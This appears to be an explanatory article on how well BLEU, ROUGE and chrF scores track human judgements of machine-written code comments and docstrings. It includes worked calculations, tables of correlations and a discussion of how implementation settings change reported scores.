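# Whether BLEU, ROUGE and chrF measure the quality of LLM-generated code documentation

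## What is good code documentation, and how is a metric checked against people?

BLEU, ROUGE and chrF are automatic scores for machine-written text. Each one measures how much wording a text shares with a version that a person wrote. Translation researchers devised BLEU and chrF, summarisation researchers devised ROUGE, and software engineering researchers now use all three to compare systems that write documentation for code. Most of these systems are now large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, usually including source code. An LLM can describe a function when a user puts it in a prompt. Comparing systems by these scores assumes that a higher score means better documentation. To check this, researchers ask programmers to rate the same texts and then compare the ratings with the scores. The result depends heavily on what the programmers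 rate and how the researchers make the comparison.

### Docstrings, references and candidates

Code documentation is natural-language text that explains code. Nearly all the research on these scores concerns a narrow part of it, comments on single functions. In Python such a comment usually takes the form of a docstring, which Goodger and van Rossum (2001), in *PEP 257*, define as a string literal that comes first in a function, class, method or module. Here is a small function with one:

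```python
def middle(values):
    """Return the middle value of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Python stores the sentence in triple quotes with the function so that other tools can display it, but the sentence does not affect the computation. Under Goodger and van Rossum's conventions, a function's docstring should summarise its behaviour and document its arguments, return values, side effects, exceptions and any restrictions on when to call it, where these apply. The one-line docstring above covers little of this, but it is a code summary, a short description of what a piece of code does. Most studies test texts of about this length. In *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality*, Hu, Chen and colleagues worked with Java comments that averaged under twelve words.

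To test a system, researchers hide the docstring and have the system write its own. The system's text is the candidate. The hidden docstring, usually from a public repository such as GitHub, is the reference. Suppose two systems produce these candidates for `middle`:

- "Return the largest value of a non-empty list of numbers."
- "Sorts the input and picks the element halfway along, taking the later of two when the count is even."

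The "largest value" candidate shares nine of its ten words with the reference, but it is false. The longer candidate shares only "the" and "of" with the reference, but it is true and covers a case the reference leaves out, since a list of four numbers has no single middle value. BLEU, ROUGE and chrF would all score the false candidate far higher. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* that a reference can itself be poor, and that a candidate can differ from it completely and still be good.

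### What the raters score

*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Source Code Comments* (2019) separates accuracy, the extent to which a comment reflects what the code means, from content adequacy, how much of the code's information the comment misses. A comment can do well on one and badly on the other, because a comment that says very little is fairly unlikely to be wrong. Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, had thirty professional Java programmers judge summaries of 210 methods, including one named `buildSpatialQueryString`. A neural network's summary of that method was "build a query from the given string". The developer's own comment added that the query was spatial and used the syntax of a particular search plugin. On a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, the network's summary got 1.5 for accuracy and 4 for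 completeness, while the developer's got 2.5 and 3.

Conciseness is the absence of unnecessary information. Fluency, which some studies call naturalness, covers grammar and flow regardless of content. It no longer distinguishes systems well. The three comment generators that Hu and colleagues tested, all older than today's LLMs, averaged 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 for fluency, close to the 4.7 of human comments. For content adequacy, the generators averaged 1.48 to 3.21, against 4.45 for human comments. Crupi and colleagues widened the category to "fluency & understandability" because they expected modern models to write hardly any clumsy text.

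Usefulness is the most direct of the qualities and also the loosest. Hu and colleagues gave their raters a worded scale for each quality, and two of these scales, in paraphrase, look like this:

| Score | Content adequacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lacks a lot of very important information, enough to hinder understanding | Totally useless |
| 2 | Lacks some very important information, enough to hinder understanding | Useless |
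| 3 | Lacks some information, but nothing the reader needs to understand the code | Somewhat useful |
| 4 | Lacks a little information, none of it needed | Useful |
| 5 | Lacks nothing | Very useful |

The adequacy scale gives raters something to look for, but on the usefulness scale raters have to decide for themselves what "useful" means. In interviews afterwards, some of them dismissed implementation details because they wanted to know how to use the code.

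Studies that use the same label, such as "adequacy", can ask raters different questions. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) gives the questions used for four datasets. In one, raters judged adequacy by whether the summary lacked information that a reader needs to understand the code. In another, adequacy meant how much of the code's functional meaning the summary preserved, which is closer to accuracy. Raters for a third dataset judged only whether the summary helped to explain why the method exists in the project, so a perfectly accurate description of what the code does could still be rated poorly.

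### Quality or likeness to the reference

In some studies, raters judge how similar the candidate is to the reference rather than how good it is. Hu and colleagues note that raters in some earlier work did this without seeing the code, so they could not tell whether either text described it correctly. Similarity ratings are a fair test of whether a score captures similarity, but they test documentation quality only to the extent that the reference is accurate and complete.

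BLEU can fail when a generated comment improves on its reference. *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (2024) had raters grade how nearly equivalent a generated Java comment was to the original, from 1 for "definitely not" to 4 for "definitely", with an extra grade of 4+ for equivalent comments that contained additional information. BLEU tended to rise with the grade up to 4, but it was so much lower for comments graded 4+ that it did not distinguish them from those graded 1.

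Haque and colleagues collected ratings of quality and similarity separately within one survey. Each programmer first saw the code with a single summary, either the candidate or the reference, and judged its accuracy, missing information and unnecessary information. The survey then showed the other summary and asked whether the two were similar. In *CodeExp* (2022), a project on generating longer docstrings, raters scored the original docstring alongside the generated ones without knowing which was which.

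### Comparing two columns of numbers

Each text has a metric score and a human rating, usually an average over several people. The standard check is the correlation coefficient between the two, which ranges from −1 (exact reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) lists Pearson, Spearman and Kendall as the widely used coefficients.

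Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points on a plot of scores against ratings come to a straight line. Spearman's compares only the rank orders, which matters when scores bunch up. If a metric gives five summaries 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, and raters give them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two orders match, so Spearman's coefficient is 1, but Pearson's is about 0.78.

Now let the orders differ. The metric ranks five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the raters rank the same summaries 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Four of the summaries are one place apart and the last is in the same place, so the squared differences (d²) add up to 4. With n = 5 summaries, Spearman's formula gives

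ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Kendall's coefficient compares how the metric and the raters order each pair of summaries. Five summaries make ten pairs, and the metric and the raters agree on the order of eight and disagree on two, so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, a value of 0.6 means that they order 80 percent of pairs the same way, and a value of 0 means that they do so for half, as expected by chance. *CodeExp* also counts tied pairs in the denominator, which pulls the coefficient towards zero.

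A Kendall correlation from one paper cannot be compared with a Spearman correlation from another. In Haque and colleagues' data, BLEU's correlation with programmers' similarity ratings is 0.72 by Spearman and 0.54 by Kendall. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes how researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with different coefficients and with human judgements of uneven quality.

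The quality the raters judged matters at least as much as the choice of correlation coefficient. BLEU's Spearman correlation with the programmers' ratings is 0.72 for similarity to the reference but 0.45 for accuracy. The programmers' own similarity and accuracy ratings correlated at only 0.55, so a metric that reproduced their similarity ratings exactly would also have reached only 0.55 on accuracy in this data. Most of BLEU's shortfall on accuracy therefore seems to come from relying on a reference at all, and little from how it counts words.

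Robinson and Kummerfeld apply the same tool to the human ratings and report a correlation of 0.83 between content adequacy and raters' overall score, compared with 0.60 for conciseness and 0.54 for fluency. They credit these figures to the data of Haque and colleagues, but that data has no overall score, so the figures presumably come from a 2021 dataset by Roy and colleagues, which does. Content adequacy is therefore the obvious choice if one quality has to represent the rest.

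Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, object to judging metrics by their correlation with human ratings. They argue that correlation assumes a constant relationship between scores and ratings, is distorted by ties and lopsided ratings, and has no reference point for how well people agree with each other. They instead fit a regression that predicts human ratings from a metric's scores, then place its performance on a scale from a constant guess to human agreement. They tried this on a different task, rewriting text in a given style in ten languages. LLM judges (LLMs prompted to rate texts) had clearly higher correlations with people than simpler metrics did, but after calibration some of the simpler metrics captured style at least as well. Studies of code documentation mostly report plain correlations, so their rankings of metrics could change under another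 method.

### Ordering systems and ordering summaries

A researcher comparing two documentation systems needs a metric whose average scores put the systems in the right order. A developer who wants to know whether one docstring is good needs a reliable score for that docstring, which is a much stricter requirement. The invented numbers below show how a metric can meet the first requirement but not the second. Each cell gives the human rating, then the metric score.

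| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 / 30 | 2 / 10 | 3 / 20 |
| Function 2 | 2 / 20 | 3 / 30 | 4 / 10 |
| Function 3 | 3 / 10 | 4 / 35 | 5 / 75 |
| Average | 2 / 20 | 3 / 25 | 4 / 35 |

Both sets of averages rise from A to C, so system-level agreement is perfect. But for function 1 the worst summary has the top score, and for function 2 the best summary has the lowest. Spearman's coefficient is −0.5 for each of those functions and 1 for function 3, so the mean is 0. The system averages still agree because the wide margins on function 3 outweigh the mistakes on the other two.

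*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) defines both levels. System-level correlation compares the systems' averages, while summary-level correlation compares the systems' outputs on each input and then averages over inputs. In the paper's tests on summaries of news articles, the correlation between ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and human judgments was about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 at the summary level.

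Studies of code cannot always follow that definition. Haque and colleagues tested only one system, so each function had one summary and the summaries could not be ranked within a function. They instead pooled all the summaries into one list. This is still a form of summary-level agreement, but it can give a different result. Pooling the nine summaries in the table gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.33, between the earlier values of 0 and 1.

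System-level correlations tend to be higher, but they rest on very few data points. An experiment with sixteen systems has only sixteen averages, however many summaries went into them. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, Deutsch and colleagues calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the system-level Kendall coefficient that ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on one such set, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9 to 54 percent of system pairs in the wrong order. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) reports a case where every correlation was statistically significant for single sentences, but only one between a metric and a human rating was significant for systems. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgement is near 0 among systems with very similar scores, which are often the systems a researcher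 most wants to tell apart.

### When the raters disagree

When two programmers judged the same summary for Haque and colleagues, they gave the same answer about 45 percent of the time. On the similarity question, another 42 percent of pairs were one step apart. These percentages include agreement by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha is a common way to correct for it. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If raters disagree 30 percent as much as expected by chance, alpha is 0.7. The version for ordered scales counts a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

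Crupi and colleagues treat agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Their own raters' agreement on content adequacy was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. They calculated agreement of only about 0.2 for the content adequacy ratings in Roy and colleagues' dataset, which was one reason they collected new ratings.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any metric can correlate with their ratings, because no metric can predict the part of a rating that depends on who gave it. Suppose half the variance in one person's ratings reflects real differences between the texts and the other half is noise. A metric that tracked the real differences perfectly would correlate with that person's ratings at √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging the ratings of three such people reduces the noise and raises the maximum correlation to about 0.87. With an alpha of 0.2 and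 three raters per summary, the maximum is roughly 0.65, if we treat alpha as an approximation of a single rater's reliability. A correlation of 0.3 with ratings like that is weak, but it counts less against the metric than 0.3 would if the raters agreed.

Hu and colleagues' best metric correlated with human ratings at about 0.7, and their raters correlated with each other at 0.81 on content adequacy. They compared the metric with the average of up to six people, after dropping raters who agreed poorly with the rest, and such an average is much steadier than one person's rating. If 0.81 is the typical correlation between two individual raters, the same arithmetic puts the highest correlation the metric could have reached at about 0.98, so the gap is closer to 0.3 than to 0.1. The raters' correlation on naturalness was only 0.51. The average naturalness ratings were all above 4, so this probably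 reflects how little the comments differed more than any confusion among the raters.

Haque and colleagues argue that disagreement between raters often reflects a valid diversity of opinion rather than noise. Some of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that senior developers can read the code directly and don't need comments that others would find helpful. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends grouping texts by how uncertain their human ratings are before comparing those ratings with a machine's, because one overall correlation can hide where the machine goes wrong.

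## How do BLEU, ROUGE and chrF turn two texts into a score?

BLEU, ROUGE and chrF each cut the candidate and the reference into short pieces, count the pieces they have in common and convert the counts into a single number. The calculation doesn't use the code itself.

Suppose a function searches a list of users for a name and returns the first match, or `None` if nobody matches. The reference is "Returns the first user with the given name". Three candidates are enough to show how the metrics behave:

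- The "last" candidate is false: "Returns the last user with the given name".
- The paraphrase is true: "Finds a user by name and gives back the earliest match".
- The long candidate repeats the reference and adds 24 words, all of them true: "comparing names exactly and in the order in which they were added and returns None when no user in the list has that name".

### BLEU

BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference. It normally uses runs of one to four words. Seven of the eight words in the "last" candidate are in the reference. Five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words match, since the wrong word is in both "the last" and "last user". Only two of its five four-word runs match.

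BLEU clips the counts, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, a candidate that consisted of "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision. The long candidate contains "the" four times and the reference contains it twice, so only two of the four count. Over all 32 words of the long candidate, clipping reduces the number of matches from 12 to 8.

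| Length of run | "Last" candidate | Paraphrase | Long candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7/8 | 3/11 | 8/32 |
| 2 words | 5/7 | 0/10 | 7/31 |
| 3 words | 3/6 | 0/9 | 6/30 |
| 4 words | 2/5 | 0/8 | 5/29 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 59.5 | 0 | 21.0 |

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. For the "last" candidate, the product is 1/8 and its fourth root is 0.595, which most papers write as 59.5. The geometric mean is zero if any of the precisions is zero. The paraphrase shares "user", "name" and "the" with the reference but no pair of neighbouring words, so its mean is zero despite the three matches.

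Precision alone would favour very short candidates. "Returns the first user" leaves out half the reference, but every n-gram in it matches. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, then

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. "Returns the first user" has four words against eight, so BP is e^(−1), or 0.37, and BLEU is 36.8. The three main candidates are all at least as long as the reference and incur no penalty. The long candidate still drops to 21.0, because the 24 extra words increase the denominators and add no matches.

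*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reprints Google's guide to interpreting BLEU scores for translations. Scores from 50 to 60 indicate very high quality, adequate and fluent translations, and scores from 20 to 29 indicate a clear gist with significant grammatical errors. Scores below 10 indicate almost useless translations. By that guide, the false sentence would be rated very high quality and the true paraphrase almost useless.

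### ROUGE and METEOR

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs, with the same clipping. Unlike BLEU, ROUGE also uses recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. Studies of code comments usually combine precision P and recall R in an F-score:

F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Deleting "first" from the reference and "last" from the false candidate leaves the same seven words in both texts, so the subsequence has length 7. The paraphrase contains three of the reference's words, in the order "user", "name", "the". The reference has no "the" after "name", so the subsequence can include only two of the three. Precision is therefore 2/11 and recall is 2/8. The table gives precision, recall and the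 F-score for each candidate.

| | "Last" candidate | Paraphrase | Long candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 7/8, 7/8: 0.875 | 3/11, 3/8: 0.32 | 8/32, 8/8: 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 5/7, 5/7: 0.71 | 0/10, 0/7: 0 | 7/31, 7/7: 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 7/8, 7/8: 0.875 | 2/11, 2/8: 0.21 | 8/32, 8/8: 0.40 |

ROUGE-L is the most common version of ROUGE in work on code comments. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Code Comment Generation by Retrieving for Generation* (2024) cites earlier studies that considered ROUGE-L better suited to generated text than the other ROUGE scores.

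METEOR, which many studies also report, pairs single words across the two texts when they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms in the WordNet database. *ComFormer* (2021) describes the score as based on a weighted harmonic mean of single-word precision and recall.

### chrF and chrF++

To a word-based metric, "return" and "returns" are as different as "return" and "delete". chrF counts runs of characters instead, from one to six characters long, so related word forms get partial credit. It averages precision over the six lengths, does the same for recall, and combines the two averages. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, gives the general formula:

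F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets how much more recall weighs than precision. With β = 1 this is the F-score used for ROUGE above, and chrF usually uses β = 2.

Take the two words that differ in the false candidate. The character pairs in "last" are la, as and st, and those in "first" are fi, ir, rs and st. One pair matches, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/4, and

F₂ = 5 × 1/3 × 1/4 / (4 × 1/3 + 1/4) = 5/19 ≈ 0.26

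A word-based metric would score this pair of words 0. The partial credit here comes from the shared "st", which has nothing to do with what either word means.

The full calculation below follows the default settings of SacreBLEU, a program that computes BLEU and chrF. These settings remove spaces, treat capital and lowercase letters as different, and use β = 2. The reference has 35 characters without spaces, which gives 35 single characters, 34 pairs, and so on down to 30 runs of six. Each cell gives the number of matches out of the candidate's total.

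| Length of run | Reference total | "Last" candidate | Paraphrase | Long candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 35 | 32/34 | 27/44 | 35/133 |
| 2 characters | 34 | 30/33 | 12/43 | 34/132 |
| 3 characters | 33 | 28/32 | 7/42 | 33/131 |
| 4 characters | 32 | 26/31 | 3/41 | 32/130 |
| 5 characters | 31 | 24/30 | 0/40 | 31/129 |
| 6 characters | 30 | 22/29 | 0/39 | 30/128 |
| Average precision | | 0.854 | 0.189 | 0.249 |
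| Average recall | | 0.828 | 0.238 | 1 |
| chrF (β = 2) | | 83.3 | 22.6 | 62.4 |

The long candidate scores much higher under chrF than under BLEU because it contains the whole reference and chrF gives recall more weight. The paraphrase no longer gets zero, but over half of its score of 22.6 comes from matching single characters, and almost any two English sentences have many letters in common. All three metrics rank the candidates in the same order, with the false one first and the paraphrase last.

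chrF++ adds single words and pairs of words to the six character lengths, so it averages over eight sets of counts. The three candidates then score 82.3, 21.4 and 62.0, which is hardly a change. Popović added the words because purely word-based scores were often too low for good translations, while chrF seemed slightly too generous to some bad ones. The gain was small. The average Pearson correlation with human scores for translated sentences rose from 0.574 to 0.585. Popović also tested each length of run separately, and word runs of four did worst, at 0.414, against 0.537 for single words. BLEU gives both the same weight.

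### Why "BLEU" names several measures

Two programs that follow the BLEU formula can give the same texts different scores. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes BLEU as a family of methods with settings that papers often fail to report. One of these settings is the number of references. In Post's test, an English–Finnish translation system scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two. A function normally has only one docstring to serve as a reference, so the settings that matter most for code documentation are the level at which the score is calculated, smoothing, tokenisation and letter case.

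Papineni and colleagues, who introduced BLEU, designed it to score a whole test set, or corpus. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and the totals over all the candidates and then applies the formula once, so long candidates have more influence because they contain more n-grams. Sentence-level BLEU scores each candidate separately and averages the scores, so every candidate counts equally. If the three candidates above were a system's entire output, the combined precisions would be 18/51, 12/48, 9/45 and 7/42, and corpus-level BLEU would be 23.3. Sentence-level BLEU would be 26.8, the average of 59.5, 0 and 21.0. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Code Comment Generation by Retrieving for Generation* reports both corpus-level and sentence-level BLEU.

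Smoothing matters mainly at the sentence level. Across a large test set there is nearly always a matching four-word run somewhere, but a single short comment often has none, and unsmoothed BLEU is then zero however many words match. Smoothing replaces the zero counts with something positive. The choice of replacement makes a large difference to the paraphrase, which has three zeros:

| What replaces a zero count | BLEU of the paraphrase |
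|---|---|
| Nothing (unsmoothed) | 0 |
| "Method 4" in the corrected version of NLTK, a Python language toolkit | 2.8 |
| SacreBLEU's default, which halves the replacement at each further zero | 4.9 |
| One added to matches and totals for runs of two or more words | 12.9 |
| One added to matches and totals for all runs | 13.5 |
| "Method 4" in NLTK 3.2.2 to 3.4, which contained an error | 25.5 |

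Tokenisation splits text into the units that the metric treats as words. Comments on code are full of brackets, dots and underscores, so tokenisation can matter more here than in ordinary prose. In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a reference containing "calls function foo()" and a candidate containing "uses function foo()". If the program splits only at spaces, the two phrases share one pair of adjacent words and no longer run. If it also splits off the brackets, they share three adjacent pairs, two runs of three tokens and one run of four. Splitting off the brackets raises one sentence-level version of BLEU by over 15 points and another by nearly 40.

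Letter case has a similar effect. If the "last" candidate began with a small r, a case-sensitive program would no longer match "returns" with "Returns", and BLEU would fall from 59.5 to 54.1. Post scored one system's German-to-English translations at 31.2 with a common tokeniser and at 33.0 with the one in the official scoring script. Converting everything to lower case raised the 33.0 to 34.2. Across twelve language pairs, Post found that differences in text preparation shifted the score by about one point on average, and that letter case had the biggest effect. Post could not tell for certain which configuration had produced the published scores in four of seven well-cited translation papers.

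Gros and colleagues tested how much this matters for comments by running seven BLEU implementations on the same 5,000 pairs of comments, each pair taken from two different methods in the same Java class. The scores ranged from 21.2 to 24.8. All three unsmoothed or lightly smoothed corpus-level versions were among the four highest, at 24.6 to 24.8, while the versions that add one to the counts were the lowest, at 21.2 to 21.5. They considered this spread large compared with the improvements papers reported at the time. A new system could appear to beat an old one just because its developers used a different BLEU implementation.

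Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes ordinary text, does its own tokenising and prints a signature that records the settings. Two scores on the same test set are comparable if their signatures match. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores. However, *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many left out the signature and some compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs.

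### Six versions of BLEU on the same summaries

Shi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how these choices affect code summarisation. They trained five pre-LLM systems to summarise Java methods, then scored the summaries with six versions of BLEU that earlier papers had used. Most of the version names come from Gros and colleagues. The table shows the scores of three systems (CodeNN, Astattgru and Deepcom) on TL-CodeSum, a dataset of about 87,000 methods. The last two columns give the Kendall correlation with human judgements for single summaries and for random batches of 100.

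| Version | Level and smoothing | CodeNN | Astattgru | Deepcom | τ, single | τ, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-DM | Sentence, none | 52.0 | 50.9 | 40.2 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| BLEU-DC | Sentence, method 4 | 36.5 | 35.8 | 24.5 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| BLEU-NCS | Sentence, one added for all runs | 33.8 | 32.6 | 22.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| BLEU-CN | Sentence, one added for runs of two or more | 33.1 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
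| BLEU-RC | Sentence, a negligible amount added | 26.3 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| BLEU-FC | Corpus, none | 26.0 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Deepcom's score more than triples between the bottom row and the top one, though its summaries are the same. The ranking of the systems is much more stable. The two systems missing from the table, Rencos and NCS, take first and second place under all six versions. The only change is that Astattgru overtakes CodeNN under BLEU-FC, and the gap between them is about one point whichever is ahead. That change disappeared when Shi and colleagues removed duplicated examples from the test set.

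Comparing scores across papers is much riskier. The best reported scores were 38.17 for Deepcom and 19.61 for Astattgru, but the first came from BLEU-DM and the second from BLEU-FC, on different datasets. When Shi and colleagues used the same data and the same BLEU version for both, Astattgru scored higher every time. They also found that one paper had taken scores from an earlier paper that used a different BLEU implementation, and that a third paper had then copied those scores from the second.

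Much of the spread in the table comes from software errors. In NLTK 3.2, the unsmoothed setting left zero precisions out of the geometric mean. For the paraphrase, that would leave only the single-word precision of 3/11 and raise the score from 0 to 27. When Shi and colleagues rescored CodeNN's summaries with later versions of NLTK, BLEU-DM fell from 52.0 to 26.3, the same as BLEU-RC. Errors in method 4 also affected CodeNN's BLEU-DC, which was 36.5 in the older versions, 42.4 in version 3.5 and 28.4 with a correction that Shi and colleagues submitted and NLTK adopted in version 3.6. In version 3.5, the replacement for a zero precision could exceed 700 percent if the summary had fewer than five words. If a paper says only "we computed BLEU with NLTK", readers therefore can't tell what its scores mean.

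To compare the metrics with human judgment, Shi and colleagues sampled 300 generated summaries. Five annotators with over two years of development experience rated how close each summary was in meaning to its reference, from 0 to 4, and agreed very well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). Shi and colleagues used the corrected software to compute the correlations, and BLEU-DC correlated most strongly with the ratings for single summaries and for every batch size.

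They credit this to method 4, which removes the zeros without inflating the precision much. Suppose a four-word summary's only four-word run does not match, so its four-word precision is zero, but its other precisions are above zero. Adding one to the count and to the total gives a precision of 1/2 for a complete miss, while corrected method 4 gives 0.14. Code summaries are often short, so inflated values like 1/2 are likely to disturb the ranking. Leaving the zeros alone is also a problem, because a summary with three matching words then gets 0, the same as a summary with none.

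The evidence supports BLEU-DC more strongly than it supports smoothing in general. All three smoothed versions had higher Kendall coefficients than the unsmoothed versions on single summaries. But the unsmoothed versions had a Spearman coefficient of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for BLEU-CN and 0.53 for BLEU-NCS. Only BLEU-DC, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.75, did better than the unsmoothed versions on both measures.

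BLEU-FC's low correlation on batches may be partly due to how Shi and colleagues set up the test. They averaged the ratings of a batch's summaries to get its human score, so each summary counted equally, as in sentence-level BLEU. Corpus-level BLEU gives longer summaries more weight, so it was bound to match that average less well. The batches were also random samples rather than the outputs of competing systems, so the correlations do not show how well any version of BLEU ranks systems. BLEU-DC had the highest correlation, but with ratings of similarity rather than of accuracy or usefulness.

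The choice of test data can matter more than the choice of BLEU version. About 20 percent of TL-CodeSum consisted of exact duplicates, so systems could score well on part of the test set by reproducing comments seen in training. After Shi and colleagues removed the duplicates from the test set, CodeNN's BLEU-FC fell from 26.0 to 8.9. Rencos, which looks up similar code in its training data, was the best system on TL-CodeSum, but NCS beat it by 18.1 to 15.5 on Funcom, a larger dataset without exact duplicates. The choice of preprocessing, such as whether to split `getUserName` into separate words, changed scores by −18 to +25 percent.

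### The same choices in ROUGE and chrF

For ROUGE, the main choice is which number to report. The long candidate has a ROUGE-L recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.25 and an ordinary F-score of 0.40. Reporting recall alone would rank the long candidate above the false one, at 1.0 against 0.875, and reverse their order. Some programs use an F-score that weights recall more heavily, with β = 1.2, which gives the long candidate 0.45. If a paper labels its score only "ROUGE-L", it could be any of these.

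ROUGE programs also differ in whether they convert text to lower case, drop punctuation or reduce words to their stems, which makes "returns" match "return". For a docstring of several sentences, a program can look for one common subsequence in the whole text, or work sentence by sentence and combine the matches. The second method gives more credit to a candidate that makes the same points in a different order. For one-line summaries, the two methods give the same result.

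chrF is less sensitive to tokenisation. With spaces removed, "foo()" and "foo" are the same string, so the choice that moved BLEU by up to 40 points in Gros and colleagues' example has no effect. chrF++ loses some of this advantage because it also counts words. Letter case still matters, but less than for BLEU: a small r at the start of the "last" candidate lowers chrF from 83.3 to 80.6.

The value of β matters much more when candidates differ in length. The long candidate scores 39.9 with β = 1, 62.4 with β = 2 and 76.8 with β = 3, while the "last" candidate stays between 83 and 85. Popović chose 2 after comparing chrF scores at all three values with human scores for translations. On average, β = 2 and β = 3 did equally well and β = 1 slightly worse, but Popović was wary of going above 2 because another team had found that tuning a translation system with β = 3 made its sentences too long.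 Translations are roughly as long as their source, so overlong candidates were little concern in that data. An LLM can easily write a docstring four times as long as the reference, and β then largely determines how much the extra text lowers the score.

chrF also has more than one way of averaging over a test set. Popović's own program offers one document score that pools the counts and another that averages over the sentences, the same distinction as between corpus-level and sentence-level BLEU. SacreBLEU's signature for chrF records β, the maximum lengths of the character and word runs, the treatment of letter case and whether spaces count. In its documentation, one set of translations scores 20.8 for BLEU, 52.0 for chrF and 49.0 for chrF++, so a number that would be high for one metric can be ordinary for another.

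## Why are translation and summarisation metrics used on code comments?

BLEU, ROUGE and chrF were each checked against human judgements of translated sentences or news summaries when they were introduced. Researchers working on code comment generation adopted BLEU and ROUGE in the second half of the 2010s, along with neural networks developed for translation. Translation researchers now prefer other metrics.

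### What the original tests showed

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as a quick check for developers of translation systems, who could not wait for human raters after every small change. They tested it on five sets of English translations of Chinese news stories, three from commercial programs and two from human translators, and scored each set against two reference translations. BLEU's correlation with average human ratings was 0.99 for raters who knew only English and 0.96 for raters who also knew Chinese. But there were only five sets, and the human translators were well ahead of the programs. A correlation that high is much easier to get in such a group than among five similar programs.

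ROUGE originated in the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly competition in summarising news. Lin (2004) wrote in *ROUGE* that even a simple human evaluation on that scale would take over 3,000 hours of work. Lin tested ROUGE against ratings from the 2001 to 2003 competitions, where judges had estimated how much of a human-written summary's content each candidate covered. The table gives Pearson correlations between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average ratings, with one reference per summary.

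| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, about 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The ten-word summaries are the closest thing in these tests to a one-line code comment. ROUGE-L did very well on them, and adding three more references per summary did not improve its results. Matching longer runs of words worked less well, with ROUGE-4 down to 0.64. This is fairly good evidence for using ROUGE-L on short texts, but only for ranking whole systems. The judges also rated how well each summary covered a reference, not the quality of the summary itself.

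Lin tested a recall-only version of ROUGE-L, so these results do not strictly apply to the F-score used in most comment studies. Recall alone was reasonable at DUC because each task set a target length, so a system could do little to raise its score by writing more.

Popović introduced chrF in 2015 and tested it on the 2012 to 2014 competitions of WMT, a yearly translation workshop that later became a conference. People had ranked the competing translations, which were into English, Spanish, French, German, Czech, Russian and Hindi. Popović does not give the number of references, but WMT normally supplied one per sentence in those years. The average correlations for whole systems were:

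| Year and coefficient | chrF, β = 1 | chrF, β = 3 | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Spearman | 0.696 | not tested | 0.671 | 0.690 |
| 2013, Spearman | 0.873 | not tested | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| 2014, Pearson | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.822 |

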